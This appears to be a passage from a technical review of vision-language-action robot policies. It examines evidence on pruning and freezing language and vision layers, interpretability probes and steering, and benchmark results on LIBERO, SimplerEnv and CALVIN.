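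In these tests, the language model was the easiest part to shrink. With every other language layer removed, OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO rose from 95.0% to 98.3%, and π0.5's rose from 91.7% to 93.3%. With only the first and last language layers left, the scores were still 95.1% and 91.0%. Removing half of the vision layers instead lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score to about 84%, even though it cut less than 4% of the parameters.

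The improvements may be due more to the training budget than to the layers. Other teams report about 97% for both intact models, so the full versions here were probably undertrained, and a smaller model may learn faster. "Two layers" also understates what remains of π0.5, because Sun and colleagues kept the key and value projections of the removed layers for the action expert to use.

LIBERO's short, formulaic instructions are another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues suspect that standard benchmarks barely test language understanding. If they are right, a layer that looks useless on LIBERO might still matter in a home. On a real arm sorting parcels, π0.5 succeeded in 75.0% of grasps with all its language layers, 71.7% with half of them and 66.7% with two. Under green light, the two-layer version succeeded in only 35%.

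They also found that similarity is a mediocre guide to which layers a policy can lose. Their own score, GateProbe, multiplies the change a layer makes to the residual stream, F, by the gradient of the action loss at that point:

importance = average of |⟨∂L/∂h, F⟩|

A layer scores highly on GateProbe only if it changes the residual stream in a direction that the loss is sensitive to. With 16 of π0.5's 18 language layers removed, the success rate was 92.2% when the layers were chosen by GateProbe and 81.9% when they were chosen by cosine similarity. Nguyen and colleagues found CKA steadier than cosine similarity, but neither they nor the GateProbe team compared CKA with GateProbe.

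### A small shift with a large effect

Wulff and Cangelosi found that reversing direction words strongly affected GR00T N1.7's actions but only slightly affected CKA. The same distinction between the size of a change and the policy's sensitivity to it explains this mismatch.

They estimated the effects by attribution patching, a cheap approximation of activation patching:

effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered)ᵀ ∇M

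The first factor is the difference in activations between the two instructions, and ∇M is the gradient of the action error. A small difference can have a large effect if it lies along the gradient. CKA doesn't use the gradient, so it can't distinguish that difference from a harmless one of the same size.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that "left" and "right" have similar internal representations because they occur in similar contexts. The choice of inputs may also contribute, because the researchers could reverse directions only in instructions that contained a direction word. The CKA for this edit therefore comes from a different set of examples than the CKA for, say, an empty instruction.

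Their failure to find a clear mismatch in π0.5 is weak evidence that none exists, because the approximation they used matched real activation patching poorly in that model. The correlation between the two was 0.09, compared with 0.95 in GR00T, and at several layers the approximation estimated almost no effect where real patching had a large one.

### Do the VLM's own features survive?

If robot training leaves many of the VLM's features in place, researchers may be able to reuse tools built for language models. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* tests this on individual feed-forward neurons. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum:

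FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

Each neuron i has a fixed vector wᵢ, and the input determines that vector's weight fᵢ(x). Passing wᵢ through the model's output vocabulary gives the words the neuron makes more likely. For one neuron in PaliGemma, the top words all concern computer mice and keyboards.

The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer from PaliGemma and from a π0 policy built on it, and looked for a common theme among each neuron's top 30 words. They found themes about equally often in both models. Action tokens appeared in every layer of the policy but dominated fewer than a quarter of its neurons. The policy therefore still has many neurons with recognizable meanings, but we can't tell whether each neuron kept the same meaning, because the researchers compared only overall rates in two random samples.

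Some of these meanings affect what the robot does. The researchers chose neurons in OpenVLA whose top words related to "fast" or "slow" and held their weights at a fixed value during simulated tasks. The arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. Changing "up" neurons in late layers had about twelve times the effect of changing those in early layers.

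For tests on a real UR5 arm, the researchers first fine-tuned π0-FAST with LoRA on demonstrations at various speeds and heights, without labelling the speed or height. Activating "slow" or "low" neurons then made the movements slower or lower, more effectively than adding the word to the instruction did. Activating "fast" or "high" neurons made little difference. So steering can still work after LoRA fine-tuning, but the researchers also found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

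In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) took a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3, a text-only model, and inserted it without retraining it at the same layer of Magma, a robot policy whose language model started as Llama 3. They compared the autoencoder's features in scenes that called for opening or closing the gripper, and feature 4909 stood out. Strengthening it made the gripper stay open longer, though other features also shifted.

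Khan and colleagues found feature 4909 by using robot scenes and do not establish what it means in text, so their result does not prove that a text feature survived robot training. The autoencoder may simply have had enough directions that one of them lined up with the gripper. A stronger test would start from a feature with a known meaning in text, such as "left", and check whether it responds to matching robot inputs and moves the arm in the matching way. Khan and colleagues also tested only one simulated task.

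Other teams avoid the problem by working with the policy's own activations. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Alonso and colleagues (2026) choose the features in advance, so they can check their linear readouts and edits against known values. Grant and colleagues report that this method can change which object π0.5 picks up.

A policy can still fail when its activations are passed through an autoencoder trained on robot data. When Grant and colleagues replaced the original OpenVLA's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, success fell to zero at every layer except the last. They attribute this to OpenVLA's discrete action tokens, which can turn a small error into a wrong movement. Before steering with any autoencoder, a researcher can substitute its unedited reconstructions and check that the robot still completes its tasks.

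## Which parts can be frozen before the robot stops learning?

A frozen layer, unlike a deleted one, keeps doing what it learned from web data and only loses the ability to adapt. Even so, some robot policies fail completely when their developers freeze the language model, while at least one loses less than ten percentage points. The outcome depends heavily on how the trainable parts get information from the frozen ones.

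### What freezing keeps the same

Freezing a layer fixes its weights, but its activations for a given input stay the same only if everything before it is frozen too. Probes fitted on the original VLM therefore keep working in the first k layers if a developer freezes those layers and everything that feeds them.

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each. Layer 1 turns an input x = 2 into h = w₁x, and layer 2 turns h into y = w₂h. Suppose training has to raise the output from 3 to 4.5.

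| | w₁ | h | w₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| After training with layer 1 frozen | 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| After training with layer 2 frozen | 4.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With layer 1 frozen, h stays at 6. With layer 2 frozen, its weight doesn't change, but its output still rises by half because its input does.

In a VLA, the vision encoder, the projector and the word embeddings feed the first language layer. Training the vision encoder while freezing the early language layers therefore preserves those layers' weights but not their activations. Even in a completely frozen language model, the image activations may drift if a developer adds trainable tokens that the image tokens can attend to.

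The position of the frozen layers also affects how much computation training takes. When the frozen layers come first and nothing below them is trainable, the backward pass can stop when it reaches them. The gradient has to pass through frozen layers near the output to reach the trainable layers below.

### Freezing one part at a time

In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of the backbone before designing a softer alternative to freezing. They divided the backbone into DINOv2, SigLIP, the early language layers and the late language layers. Their first policy, MiniVLA-OFT, combines the two vision encoders with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and an action head like OpenVLA-OFT's. It started from a VLM with no robot training.

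They tested it on four SimplerEnv tasks, which they count as in-distribution, and on versions with new scenes, objects and object categories. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Frozen parts | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| DINOv2 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| All language layers | 0.0 | 1.2 |
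| Early language layers | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| The whole VLM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Freezing any of the language layers stopped the policy from learning the tasks. Freezing vision encoders seemed to help, but much of the improvement came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket. With SigLIP frozen, the policy succeeded at that task in 90% of trials, compared with 2% with nothing frozen, but at the other three tasks in only 10–12%. Without the eggplant task, only freezing DINOv2 still looks helpful. The average in-distribution success rate is then 26.7% with DINOv2 frozen, compared with 17.3% with nothing frozen, 15.3% with both encoders frozen and 11.3% with SigLIP frozen.

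The comparison also starts from a weak policy. Huang and colleagues also trained MiniVLA-VQ, which has the same backbone but encodes actions differently. With nothing frozen, it reached 44.0% success in-distribution and 32.9% out-of-distribution. Changing the action format therefore raised in-distribution success more than any choice of frozen parts did, and raised out-of-distribution success about as much as the best choice.

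The second set of experiments used VLA-Adapter, a policy with a different action module. It was trained on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, and four other LIBERO suites, whose tasks it had not been trained on, were counted as out-of-distribution.

| Frozen parts | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 2.5 |
| Both vision encoders | 92.0 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP | 73.0 | 1.0 |
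| All language layers | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| Early language layers | 91.0 | 4.5 |
| The whole VLM | 19.0 | 0.3 |

Here, freezing the early language layers gave the best out-of-distribution average, 4.5% against 2.5%. With ten trials on each of 40 tasks, that is only 18 successes in 400 episodes against 10. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the lead could easily be chance. The in-distribution gain of 8 points is harder to attribute to chance.

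### Do the tables support the general claims?

Huang and colleagues draw several general conclusions from these results, and their own tables support some better than others.

They conclude that the language model has to adapt. Freezing all its layers cut the success rate to zero in one table and from 83% to 29% in the other. This holds for the two policies as they trained them, though other teams have had much better results with a frozen language model.

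They also conclude that late language layers drive task performance, because training them while freezing the early ones raised out-of-distribution success by 1–3 points on LIBERO. On SimplerEnv, the same choice lowered out-of-distribution success from 8.9% to 2.2% and in-distribution success to zero. They didn't test the opposite arrangement, with the late layers frozen and the early ones trainable, so the experiments can't show which half matters more.

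Freezing the vision encoder reportedly gave small but consistent gains on LIBERO, yet freezing SigLIP alone lowered in-distribution performance by 10 points. Studies of other models have found that freezing the vision encoder does serious harm, so the gains seen in two small policies should not be generalized.

The evidence for protecting DINOv2 more than SigLIP is also weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues report that freezing DINOv2 has an out-of-distribution advantage of roughly 5 points. But their SimplerEnv averages differ by 3.9 points, and averaging the three kinds of test directly gives 31.8% and 29.1%, a gap of 2.7 points. On LIBERO, the gap is 2 points, or 12 successes against 4.

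Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of freezing are inconsistent between benchmarks, and the early language layers are the clearest example. The language model's size is unlikely to explain the difference, because VLA-Adapter also uses Qwen2.5-0.5B by default. But the LIBERO policy had a wrist camera and information about the robot's own position, and the SimplerEnv policy had neither. The action modules also differ. MiniVLA-OFT's action head reads only the last language layer, so the remaining trainable layers have to make the frozen layers' output useful to it. VLA-Adapter's action module reads every layer directly. Training VLA-Adapter on the SimplerEnv tasks with its early layers frozen would show whether the action module or the benchmark causes the reversal.

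Other models have also learned with the early layers of their language model frozen. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, for example, trains only the top four layers of its VLM. Word embeddings, which come before the first language layer, seem particularly safe to freeze. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing them in three VLMs changed success on one benchmark by between −3.0 and +2.2 points. The instructions still use ordinary words, so there is little reason to change their embeddings.

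### The same frozen backbone with two action modules

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Adapter*, the paper that introduced the policy, report a far better result with a frozen backbone. On LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten long tasks, they compared their design with OpenVLA-OFT's and with SmolVLA, which also keeps its VLM frozen:

| Policy with a frozen backbone | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|
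| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 77.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 86.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT is one of the strongest policies on LIBERO when its backbone can adapt, but it fails completely when the backbone is frozen. The appendix to the preprint *VLA-Adapter* (2025) attributes this failure to how the policy gets actions out of the language model. OpenVLA-OFT adds placeholder tokens to the sequence at the positions where it needs actions. The placeholders start as zeros, and the language model has to learn to fill them with relevant information about the scene. A frozen language model can't learn this, and the placeholders aren't trainable either, so the action head receives activations that were never trained to carry the information it needs.

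VLA-Adapter replaces the placeholders with 64 learned tokens, which Wang and colleagues call ActionQuery. Each token has 896 entries in the default model, for a total of 57,344 trainable numbers. The gradient of the action loss passes back through the frozen layers to these tokens, so training can adjust them to draw useful information from the image and the instruction.

The action module has as many layers as the language model, 24 in the default version. In each one, the developing action plan takes in information in three ways:

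1. It attends to the language model's activations for the image and instruction at the same depth. The layer multiplies the result by tanh(g), where g is a learned number that starts at zero, so training can introduce this information gradually.
2. It attends to the ActionQuery activations at that depth, together with the robot's own state.
3. It attends to itself, which lets the steps of the plan influence one another.

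The module has 97 million parameters, all trained from scratch. It is large relative to the 500-million-parameter language model, and it probably does some of the adapting that full fine-tuning would do inside the backbone.

VLA-Adapter still did better with LoRA in the backbone, succeeding on 95.0% of the same tasks, 8.6 points more than with the backbone frozen. The comparison with SmolVLA is less direct because its 77.0% comes from the SmolVLA paper, where one policy was trained on all four LIBERO suites together and tested ten times per task.

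Wang and colleagues' 86.4% on LIBERO-Long also seems hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' 19.0% on LIBERO-90, since both should come from the same design with the whole VLM frozen. LIBERO-90 has nine times as many tasks, but the policy reached 83.0% on it with nothing frozen, so the number of tasks can't be the only problem. Freezing the language model may also have frozen the ActionQuery tokens, which would leave VLA-Adapter with a weakness similar to OpenVLA-OFT's. Or a frozen backbone may supply enough information to distinguish ten tasks but not ninety.

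The placeholder explanation doesn't cover every failure either. MiniVLA-OFT still scored zero on SimplerEnv when only its early language layers were frozen, even though its late layers could have learned to fill the placeholders.

### SmolVLA: a policy built around a frozen VLM

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) keeps the VLM frozen throughout, even during pretraining on robot data. The main model has 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert, and uses only the first 16 layers of the language model. The expert alternates between layers that attend to the frozen VLM's keys and values and layers in which the actions attend to one another.

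Some activations inside a frozen VLM can still change during training. SmolVLA feeds the robot's joint positions into the language model as an extra token, produced by a small linear layer. *ELMO* (2026), which uses SmolVLA as a baseline, notes that the standard software trains this layer along with the expert. The token's activations can therefore drift inside the frozen VLM. The activations of the image and instruction tokens stay fixed as long as those tokens don't attend to the joint-position token.

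SmolVLA averaged 87.3% on LIBERO, where Shukor and colleagues report 86.0% for π0 and 71.8% for a π0 that started from PaliGemma without robot pretraining. Their figure for π0 is low, since Wang and colleagues list 94.2%. An independent test in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) also puts SmolVLA well behind larger policies with trained backbones. SmolVLA averaged 83.3% over the four suites and 61.0% on the long tasks, while π0.5 reached 97.0% and 94.7%. Freezing may account for only part of this gap, because π0.5 has about eight times as many parameters and saw far more robot data, and the test used faster settings for SmolVLA.

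A policy can learn a lot while its VLM stays frozen. Shukor and colleagues froze SmolVLA's VLM and pretrained only the parts around it, using about 23,000 demonstrations that hobbyists and laboratories had shared online. On a real SO-100, a cheap 3D-printed arm, this pretraining raised the average score on three tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%. π0, which they fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 61.7%.

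All their design experiments kept the VLM frozen, so they show what affects the performance of a policy with a frozen VLM, but not how much freezing reduced its performance. Each result below is an average over the four LIBERO suites, from about 400 trials.

| Design choice | Options and success rates |
|---|---|
| How the expert reads the VLM | Self-attention only 74.5%; cross-attention only 79.0%; alternating 85.5% |
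| Width of the expert, relative to the VLM | A quarter 73.8%; half 80.3%; three quarters 77.5%; equal 82.3% |
| Language layers kept | First 8 75.0%; first 16 78.5%; first 24 79.5%; all 32 80.3% |
| Where the robot's state enters, with cross-attention | VLM 80.3%; expert 73.3% |
| Where the robot's state enters, with self-attention | VLM 53.3%; expert 74.8% |

Changing how the expert connects to the VLM made a difference of 11 points, and a very narrow expert did clearly worse than a wide one. Discarding half of the language layers made little difference. In Shukor and colleagues' figures, feeding the robot's state into the VLM lowered the score by 21 points with self-attention, although they write that it helps with both kinds of attention. A frozen VLM was not trained on robot-state tokens and can't learn to interpret them, so whether they help seems to depend on the rest of the design.

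### What separates success from failure

Performance depends partly on which backbone layers the action module can read. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) tested this on a backbone with 40 language layers and an action module with 28 layers, each of which reads one backbone layer. With full fine-tuning, spreading the 28 connections across the whole backbone gave a success rate of 95.3% on LIBERO, compared with 92.5% when the module was connected only to layers 12 to 39. Access to early layers mattered most when the backbone was frozen. This makes sense because a frozen backbone passes on only what was useful for predicting words, so the action module has to get details such as an object's exact position from layers where they are still available. A trainable backbone can carry those details forward to whichever layers the module reads.

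Access to every layer isn't enough, however. π0's expert reads all of the VLM's layers, but the policy scored only 0.15 on Ferchau and colleagues' assembly tasks with the VLM frozen, compared with 0.76 after full fine-tuning. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, found a similar problem without freezing anything. They took two policies whose experts read every layer and trained the VLMs on questions about images, with no signal from the robot's actions. On three simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, the policies completed 10.3% and 14.5% of the required steps, compared with 32.9% and 36.5% when the expert's gradient could also reach the VLM. Features learned from images and text evidently lacked something these tasks needed that the expert couldn't supply alone.

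The action module's earlier training also matters, and it probably explains why freezing the VLM hurt the GR00T models far less than the π models in Chand and Villa Floran's tests. GR00T's action modules and SmolVLA's expert both learned from thousands of demonstrations with a VLM that changed little or not at all. They can therefore already use that VLM's features when training on a new task begins, whereas π0's expert had always relied on the VLM adapting too.

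VLA-Adapter shows that such a history isn't essential, since its action module starts from scratch. But it only had to learn LIBERO, where the test scenes closely match the demonstrations. Even on LIBERO, freezing usually lowers performance. *CamAct* (2026) describes a policy that learns partly from camera movements in ordinary videos. The policy reached 98.1% on LIBERO in its main setting, but 75.6% when only the action head was trained, and 65.3% when the videos were also left out.

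A frozen VLM keeps its knowledge because its weights don't change, which is why later designs such as *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) also freeze it and enlarge only the action expert. It is much less clear whether the robot benefits from that knowledge. When Shukor and colleagues moved a Lego brick to positions outside the training conditions, success fell from 90% to 50%, but this measures motor generalization, which a VLM's knowledge of the world does little to help. Huang and colleagues tested unfamiliar objects, but their policy with a frozen VLM couldn't handle familiar ones either. A better test would take a frozen-VLM policy that already works, such as SmolVLA, and test it on objects that appear in web data but in none of its demonstrations. Comparing it with a second copy trained with the VLM unfrozen would show whether the preserved knowledge gives the robot any advantage.

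## Why do studies of freezing the vision encoder disagree?

Much of the disagreement arises because "freezing the vision encoder" can mean freezing everything that processes the image, or freezing one encoder while training another beside it. The first usually lowers success, often by half or more, while the second has produced the clearest gains. The main exceptions are two small policies from Huang and colleagues, which did better on familiar tasks with both encoders frozen.

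### The evidence against freezing

The advice to train the encoder goes back to OpenVLA. Freezing the encoder during VLM training tends to produce better VLMs, but OpenVLA found the opposite for robot control. In its Franka trials, freezing the encoder lowered the success rate from 69.7% to 47.0%. With 33 trials per policy, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is about 3 to 42 percentage points.

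Another pair of their runs shows the effect of training the encoder more clearly. Training only the last language layer and the word embeddings gave a success rate of 30.3%, and training the vision encoder as well raised it to 62.1%. The developers suspected that a pretrained encoder misses fine spatial details needed for precise movements.

*VLM4VLA* repeated the test on three newer VLMs with a deliberately simple policy. The policy adds one learned token to the end of the VLM's input, and a small network turns that token's final activation into movements. It receives a single image and no information about the arm's position, so all its information about the scene has to come through the vision encoder.

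The table gives the average number of tasks completed out of five on CALVIN and the success rate on four SimplerEnv tasks. "No pretraining" means the whole network started from random weights.

| Backbone | CALVIN, all trained | CALVIN, encoder frozen | CALVIN, no pretraining | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
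| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 13.3% | 14.5% |

Freezing the encoder roughly halved the Qwen models' success rates on SimplerEnv and cut PaliGemma's by about three quarters. On CALVIN, PaliGemma did worse with a frozen encoder than with no pretraining at all. The number of trainable parameters can't explain the losses. The larger Qwen model had 7.6 billion trainable parameters with its encoder frozen, but scored well below the smaller model, which had 3.8 billion with its encoder trainable.

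The researchers tried four learning rates for the fully trained models and found little difference between them. They report no such check for the frozen versions, which might have needed a different rate. A poor learning rate could explain some of the drop from 3.51 tasks to 0.50, but probably not all of it.

### What the frozen encoder lacks

A further experiment in *VLM4VLA* shows that freezing an encoder does much less harm if the encoder has already learned from robot actions. *VLM4VLA* first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict action tokens from the real photographs in the Bridge dataset, once with the encoder trainable and once with it frozen. It then built robot policies from both versions and from the original VLM, and tested the policies on SimplerEnv.

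| Extra training on action tokens | Encoder frozen in the policy | Encoder trained in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| With the encoder frozen | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| With the encoder trainable | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Training the encoder in the first stage recovered about 63% of the performance lost by freezing it, while training only the rest of the VLM on the same data recovered almost none. The researchers conclude that features learned for answering questions about images lack something needed to control a robot arm.

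Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, try to measure what is missing. Their idea is that a useful robot policy should represent two situations as similar if they call for similar movements. They calculate a score as follows:

1. Take thousands of moments from recorded robot demonstrations. Each consists of a camera image, an instruction and the arm's movement over the next few steps.
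2. For each moment i, find the k other moments whose images and instructions produce the most similar activations in the model. Call this set S(i).
3. Find the k moments with the most similar arm movements, allowing for differences in speed. Call this set M(i).
4. Count how many moments are in both sets, and average over all N moments.

overlap = (1/Nk) Σ |S(i) ∩ M(i)|

If three of ten neighbours match on average, the overlap is 0.3. The published score also weights the shared neighbours by similarity and normalizes the result, so its values are not simple percentages. Across 12 robot policies, the score had a correlation of 0.72 with success on SimplerEnv.

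Xie and colleagues then used *VLM4VLA*'s recipe to build two policies from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of them with a frozen encoder. The frozen-encoder policy succeeded 40% less often, in relative terms, and its alignment score was 41% lower (0.0144 against 0.0245). They conclude that freezing prevents the alignment gain that ordinary training produces.

In the paper's tables, the untouched VLM scored 0.0188. Training with a frozen encoder lowered that score by 23%, while training everything raised it by 30%. The frozen encoder's output for a given image can't have changed, so the loss must have occurred in the parts that come after it. The language model may have distorted its own representations to make up for what the encoder didn't supply.

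Training length may also have contributed to the disagreement. Xie and colleagues compared each policy at its most successful checkpoint, which came after 10,000 steps for the fully trained policy and 30,000 for the one with the frozen encoder. The language model in the second policy therefore had three times as many training steps in which to drift.

A lower score also doesn't always mean a poor policy. A π0 policy trained on Bridge scored 0.0174, below PaliGemma's 0.0191, but still succeeded in 47.9% of trials. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the link between alignment and success is only a correlation. The score therefore describes the damage from freezing but doesn't establish its cause.

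### A frozen encoder beside a trainable one

Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, propose keeping a frozen encoder as an anchor while a second encoder adapts to the robot. The policy receives both outputs side by side:

z = [frozen encoder(image), trainable encoder(image)]

The dual-encoder method copies π0's single vision encoder and freezes the copy. OpenVLA already has two vision encoders, so its "dual encoder" version keeps the ordinary architecture, freezing one encoder and training the other. The paper doesn't specify which one it freezes.

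They combined this with writing the policy's movements as ordinary digits and using vision-language data for half of each training batch. Starting from the original VLMs, they trained policies on Google Robot demonstrations and tested them on four SimplerEnv tasks. The changed scenes differ in background, lighting, table texture, distracting objects and camera position.

| Version of OpenVLA | Familiar scenes | Background masked out | Changed scenes |
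|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.0% | 55.5% | 52.4% |
| Dual encoder only | 55.6% | not given | not given |
| Digits and co-training | 78.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| All three | 78.5% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On its own, the dual encoder raised success in familiar scenes by 20 points. Once the policy had the other two changes, the dual encoder added only 0.3 points in familiar scenes and 3.5 in changed ones.

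The 20-point gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. The ordinary policy did better in the changed scenes than in the familiar ones, mainly because its success at picking up a can rose from 36.7% to 67.8%. Changed scenes should be harder, so its 35.0% success rate in the familiar scenes is probably unusually low.

Grover and colleagues also replaced the instructions with synonyms written by GPT-4, such as "grasp the can". Adding the dual encoder to the other two changes again gave mixed results. Success with the reworded instructions rose from 62.5% to 84.5% for picking up a can, but fell from 82.1% to 78.2% for moving one object near another. On the can task, success with the original wording also rose, from 78.3% to 90.3%. That is about half the gain seen with the reworded instructions, so part of that gain reflects a better policy for the task rather than a better understanding of synonyms.

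They didn't test a policy with all of its vision frozen, because OpenVLA's developers had already found that this hurts performance. Their results are therefore compatible with *VLM4VLA*'s.

### Freezing on a low-cost arm

*Towards Accessible Physical AI* (Omaisan and Mohamed, 2025) found that freezing the vision encoder made almost no difference. The study trained a policy to press a button with an SO101, an inexpensive arm with an overhead camera and a wrist camera. Both versions of the policy had rank-8 LoRA adapters in the language model, and one also had adapters in the vision encoder.

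They also measured how much the policy used its cameras, by replacing the images with zeros and calculating how far the predicted actions moved.

| Demonstrations | Success rate | Effect of the images, encoder frozen | Effect of the images, encoder adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 45–52% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 68–72% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 74% frozen, 76% adapted | 4.5 | 6.2 |

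Both policies relied more on visual input when trained on more demonstrations. Adapting the encoder increased this reliance at every dataset size, but with the largest dataset it raised the success rate by only two points.

This is weak evidence that freezing is safe. Omaisan and Mohamed don't say how many trials they ran, and confirming a two-point difference would take several thousand per policy. The adapted version trained for 10,000 steps and the frozen one for 5,000. Omaisan and Mohamed also report results for 100 demonstrations but list datasets of only 20, 50 and 200. They call their model SmolVLA but give it 3.1 billion parameters, about seven times as many as SmolVLA has, so it is unclear which model they used.

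### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Policies with fully frozen encoders did badly even on unfamiliar tests. This contradicts one possible explanation for the disagreement, that freezing lowers scores on familiar tests but protects a policy on unfamiliar ones. *VLM4VLA* trained its CALVIN policies in three scenes and tested them in a fourth with different colours, and freezing still greatly reduced performance. In Kachaev and colleagues' altered tasks, the policy with a frozen encoder almost always failed.

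The idea fits the dual encoder somewhat better. When combined with the other two changes, the dual encoder helped only in the changed scenes, not in the familiar ones. But it helped only a little, and masking out the background, which also changes the image, had almost no benefit.

### The amount and variety of robot data

Freezing the encoder has greatly reduced performance with both small and large datasets, although a small dataset could favour freezing because a trainable encoder might overfit to a few hundred demonstrations. Ferchau and colleagues had only 800 demonstrations, and their policy lost most of its task progress when they froze the encoder. *VLM4VLA*'s SimplerEnv policies learned from Bridge, which has more than 50,000 demonstrations, and freezing still lost them at least 45% of their success.

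The button-pressing study is the only one here that varies both the amount of data and the treatment of the encoder. If the lower figure in each range belongs to the frozen encoder, the gap narrowed from 7 points with 50 demonstrations to 2 points with 200. The overfitting explanation predicts the opposite, but the study is too imprecise to settle the matter.

The effect of variety is harder to judge, because none of these studies varied it while comparing frozen and trained encoders. Finding one button in one workspace is a simple task for a vision encoder, and the policy also receives the robot's joint positions. This could explain why freezing reduced performance so little on that task, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

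### Robot cameras and web photographs

Pretrained encoders have seen few images of a gripper above a table, and even fewer from a simulator. *VLM4VLA* trained its SimplerEnv policies only on real photographs, so training the encoder can't have helped by getting it used to simulated images. Simulation therefore can't be the main reason that freezing hurts on that benchmark. CALVIN's training images do come from a simulator, and their unfamiliar look may add to the harm from freezing there.

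Low image resolution doesn't explain the loss either. When *VLM4VLA* raised the resolution of the CALVIN images from 224 to 768 pixels, the gap between the trained and frozen encoders widened slightly, from 1.00 to 1.12 tasks with the smaller Qwen model.

The researchers favor the explanation that control needs different features from question answering, whatever the images look like. Their action-token experiment supports this but doesn't establish it, because the encoder learned from robot photographs and robot actions at the same time. Repeating the first stage with the same photographs, but with captions instead of robot actions, would separate the two effects. If the encoder then worked just as well when frozen, it would have needed only to adapt to the robot's camera view.

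### One frozen encoder or two

The difference that best explains the disagreement is whether any vision encoder stayed trainable. In OpenVLA and *VLM4VLA*, freezing left no trainable vision encoder, and performance fell sharply. Grover and colleagues kept one trainable, and performance improved. Even in Huang and colleagues' experiments on SimplerEnv, freezing one encoder worked better than freezing both (about 31% against 20.0%).

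This makes sense if a robot policy needs both features from web training, which the frozen encoder keeps, and features learned from actions, which the trainable encoder can supply. But a trainable encoder isn't always necessary. In Huang and colleagues' LIBERO-90 test, VLA-Adapter succeeded 92% of the time with both encoders frozen, 89% with only DINOv2 frozen, 83% with everything trainable and 73% with only SigLIP frozen. This policy also had a wrist camera and information about the arm's position, so it may have depended less on what its encoders could learn.

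Evidence for a general rule about *which* encoder to freeze is weaker. Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, replaced the vision encoder in SmolVLA and π0.5 with each of four others. They froze the new encoder and the rest of the policy, trained only a small linear layer connecting the two, and measured the error in the predicted actions on LIBERO demonstrations.

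SigLIP gave the lowest error in SmolVLA on both sets of tasks. In π0.5, DINOv2 was best on LIBERO-Spatial, and the top three encoders were nearly tied on LIBERO-Object. The errors with SigLIP and DINOv2 differed by at most about 7%. Passing each policy's original encoder through the same kind of connection changed the error far more, raising it by about half in SmolVLA and halving it in π0.5. Zeng and She ran no robot trials with the new encoders, so their ranking of the encoders may not predict success, but it gives no reason to expect that Huang and colleagues' preference for freezing DINOv2 will hold in other models.

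### What the policy learned before

The results don't divide by whether fine-tuning started from a VLM or a VLA. Freezing the encoder hurt in *VLM4VLA*, which started from VLMs. It also hurt when OpenVLA's developers and Ferchau and colleagues started from robot policies, whose encoders had already adapted to robots and might seem safer to freeze.

The results better fit a narrower version of the explanation, in which an encoder trained to control one set-up may still need to adapt to another. In the action-token experiment, the encoder had already learned from the same robot and dataset as the final policy, and freezing it then did much less harm. OpenVLA's encoder had learned from other robot scenes but not from the new Franka table, and π0's had not learned from Ferchau and colleagues' assembly station.

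The rest of the policy can also learn to work with an encoder that never changes, as it does in SmolVLA. If Omaisan and Mohamed did use a version of SmolVLA, the small gap they found fits this pattern.

### The result that none of this explains

Huang and colleagues and *VLM4VLA* both started from VLMs, trained on demonstrations from Bridge and tested the same four SimplerEnv tasks. Freezing the vision encoders raised the success rate from 13.5% to 20.0% in Huang and colleagues' study but cut it from about 50% to between 13% and 26% in *VLM4VLA*. Both studies froze every encoder, and their tests, camera images and starting points are too similar to explain the opposite results. Huang and colleagues may have used a smaller part of the Bridge data, but Ferchau and colleagues' result shows that freezing can hurt performance even when the dataset is small.

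The results for the frozen policies agree quite well, since Huang and colleagues' 20.0% falls within *VLM4VLA*'s range. The large difference is between the fully trained policies, and most of it comes from a single task. Huang and colleagues' fully trained policy put the eggplant in the basket in 2% of trials, while each of the nine fully trained backbones in *VLM4VLA* did so in at least 75%.

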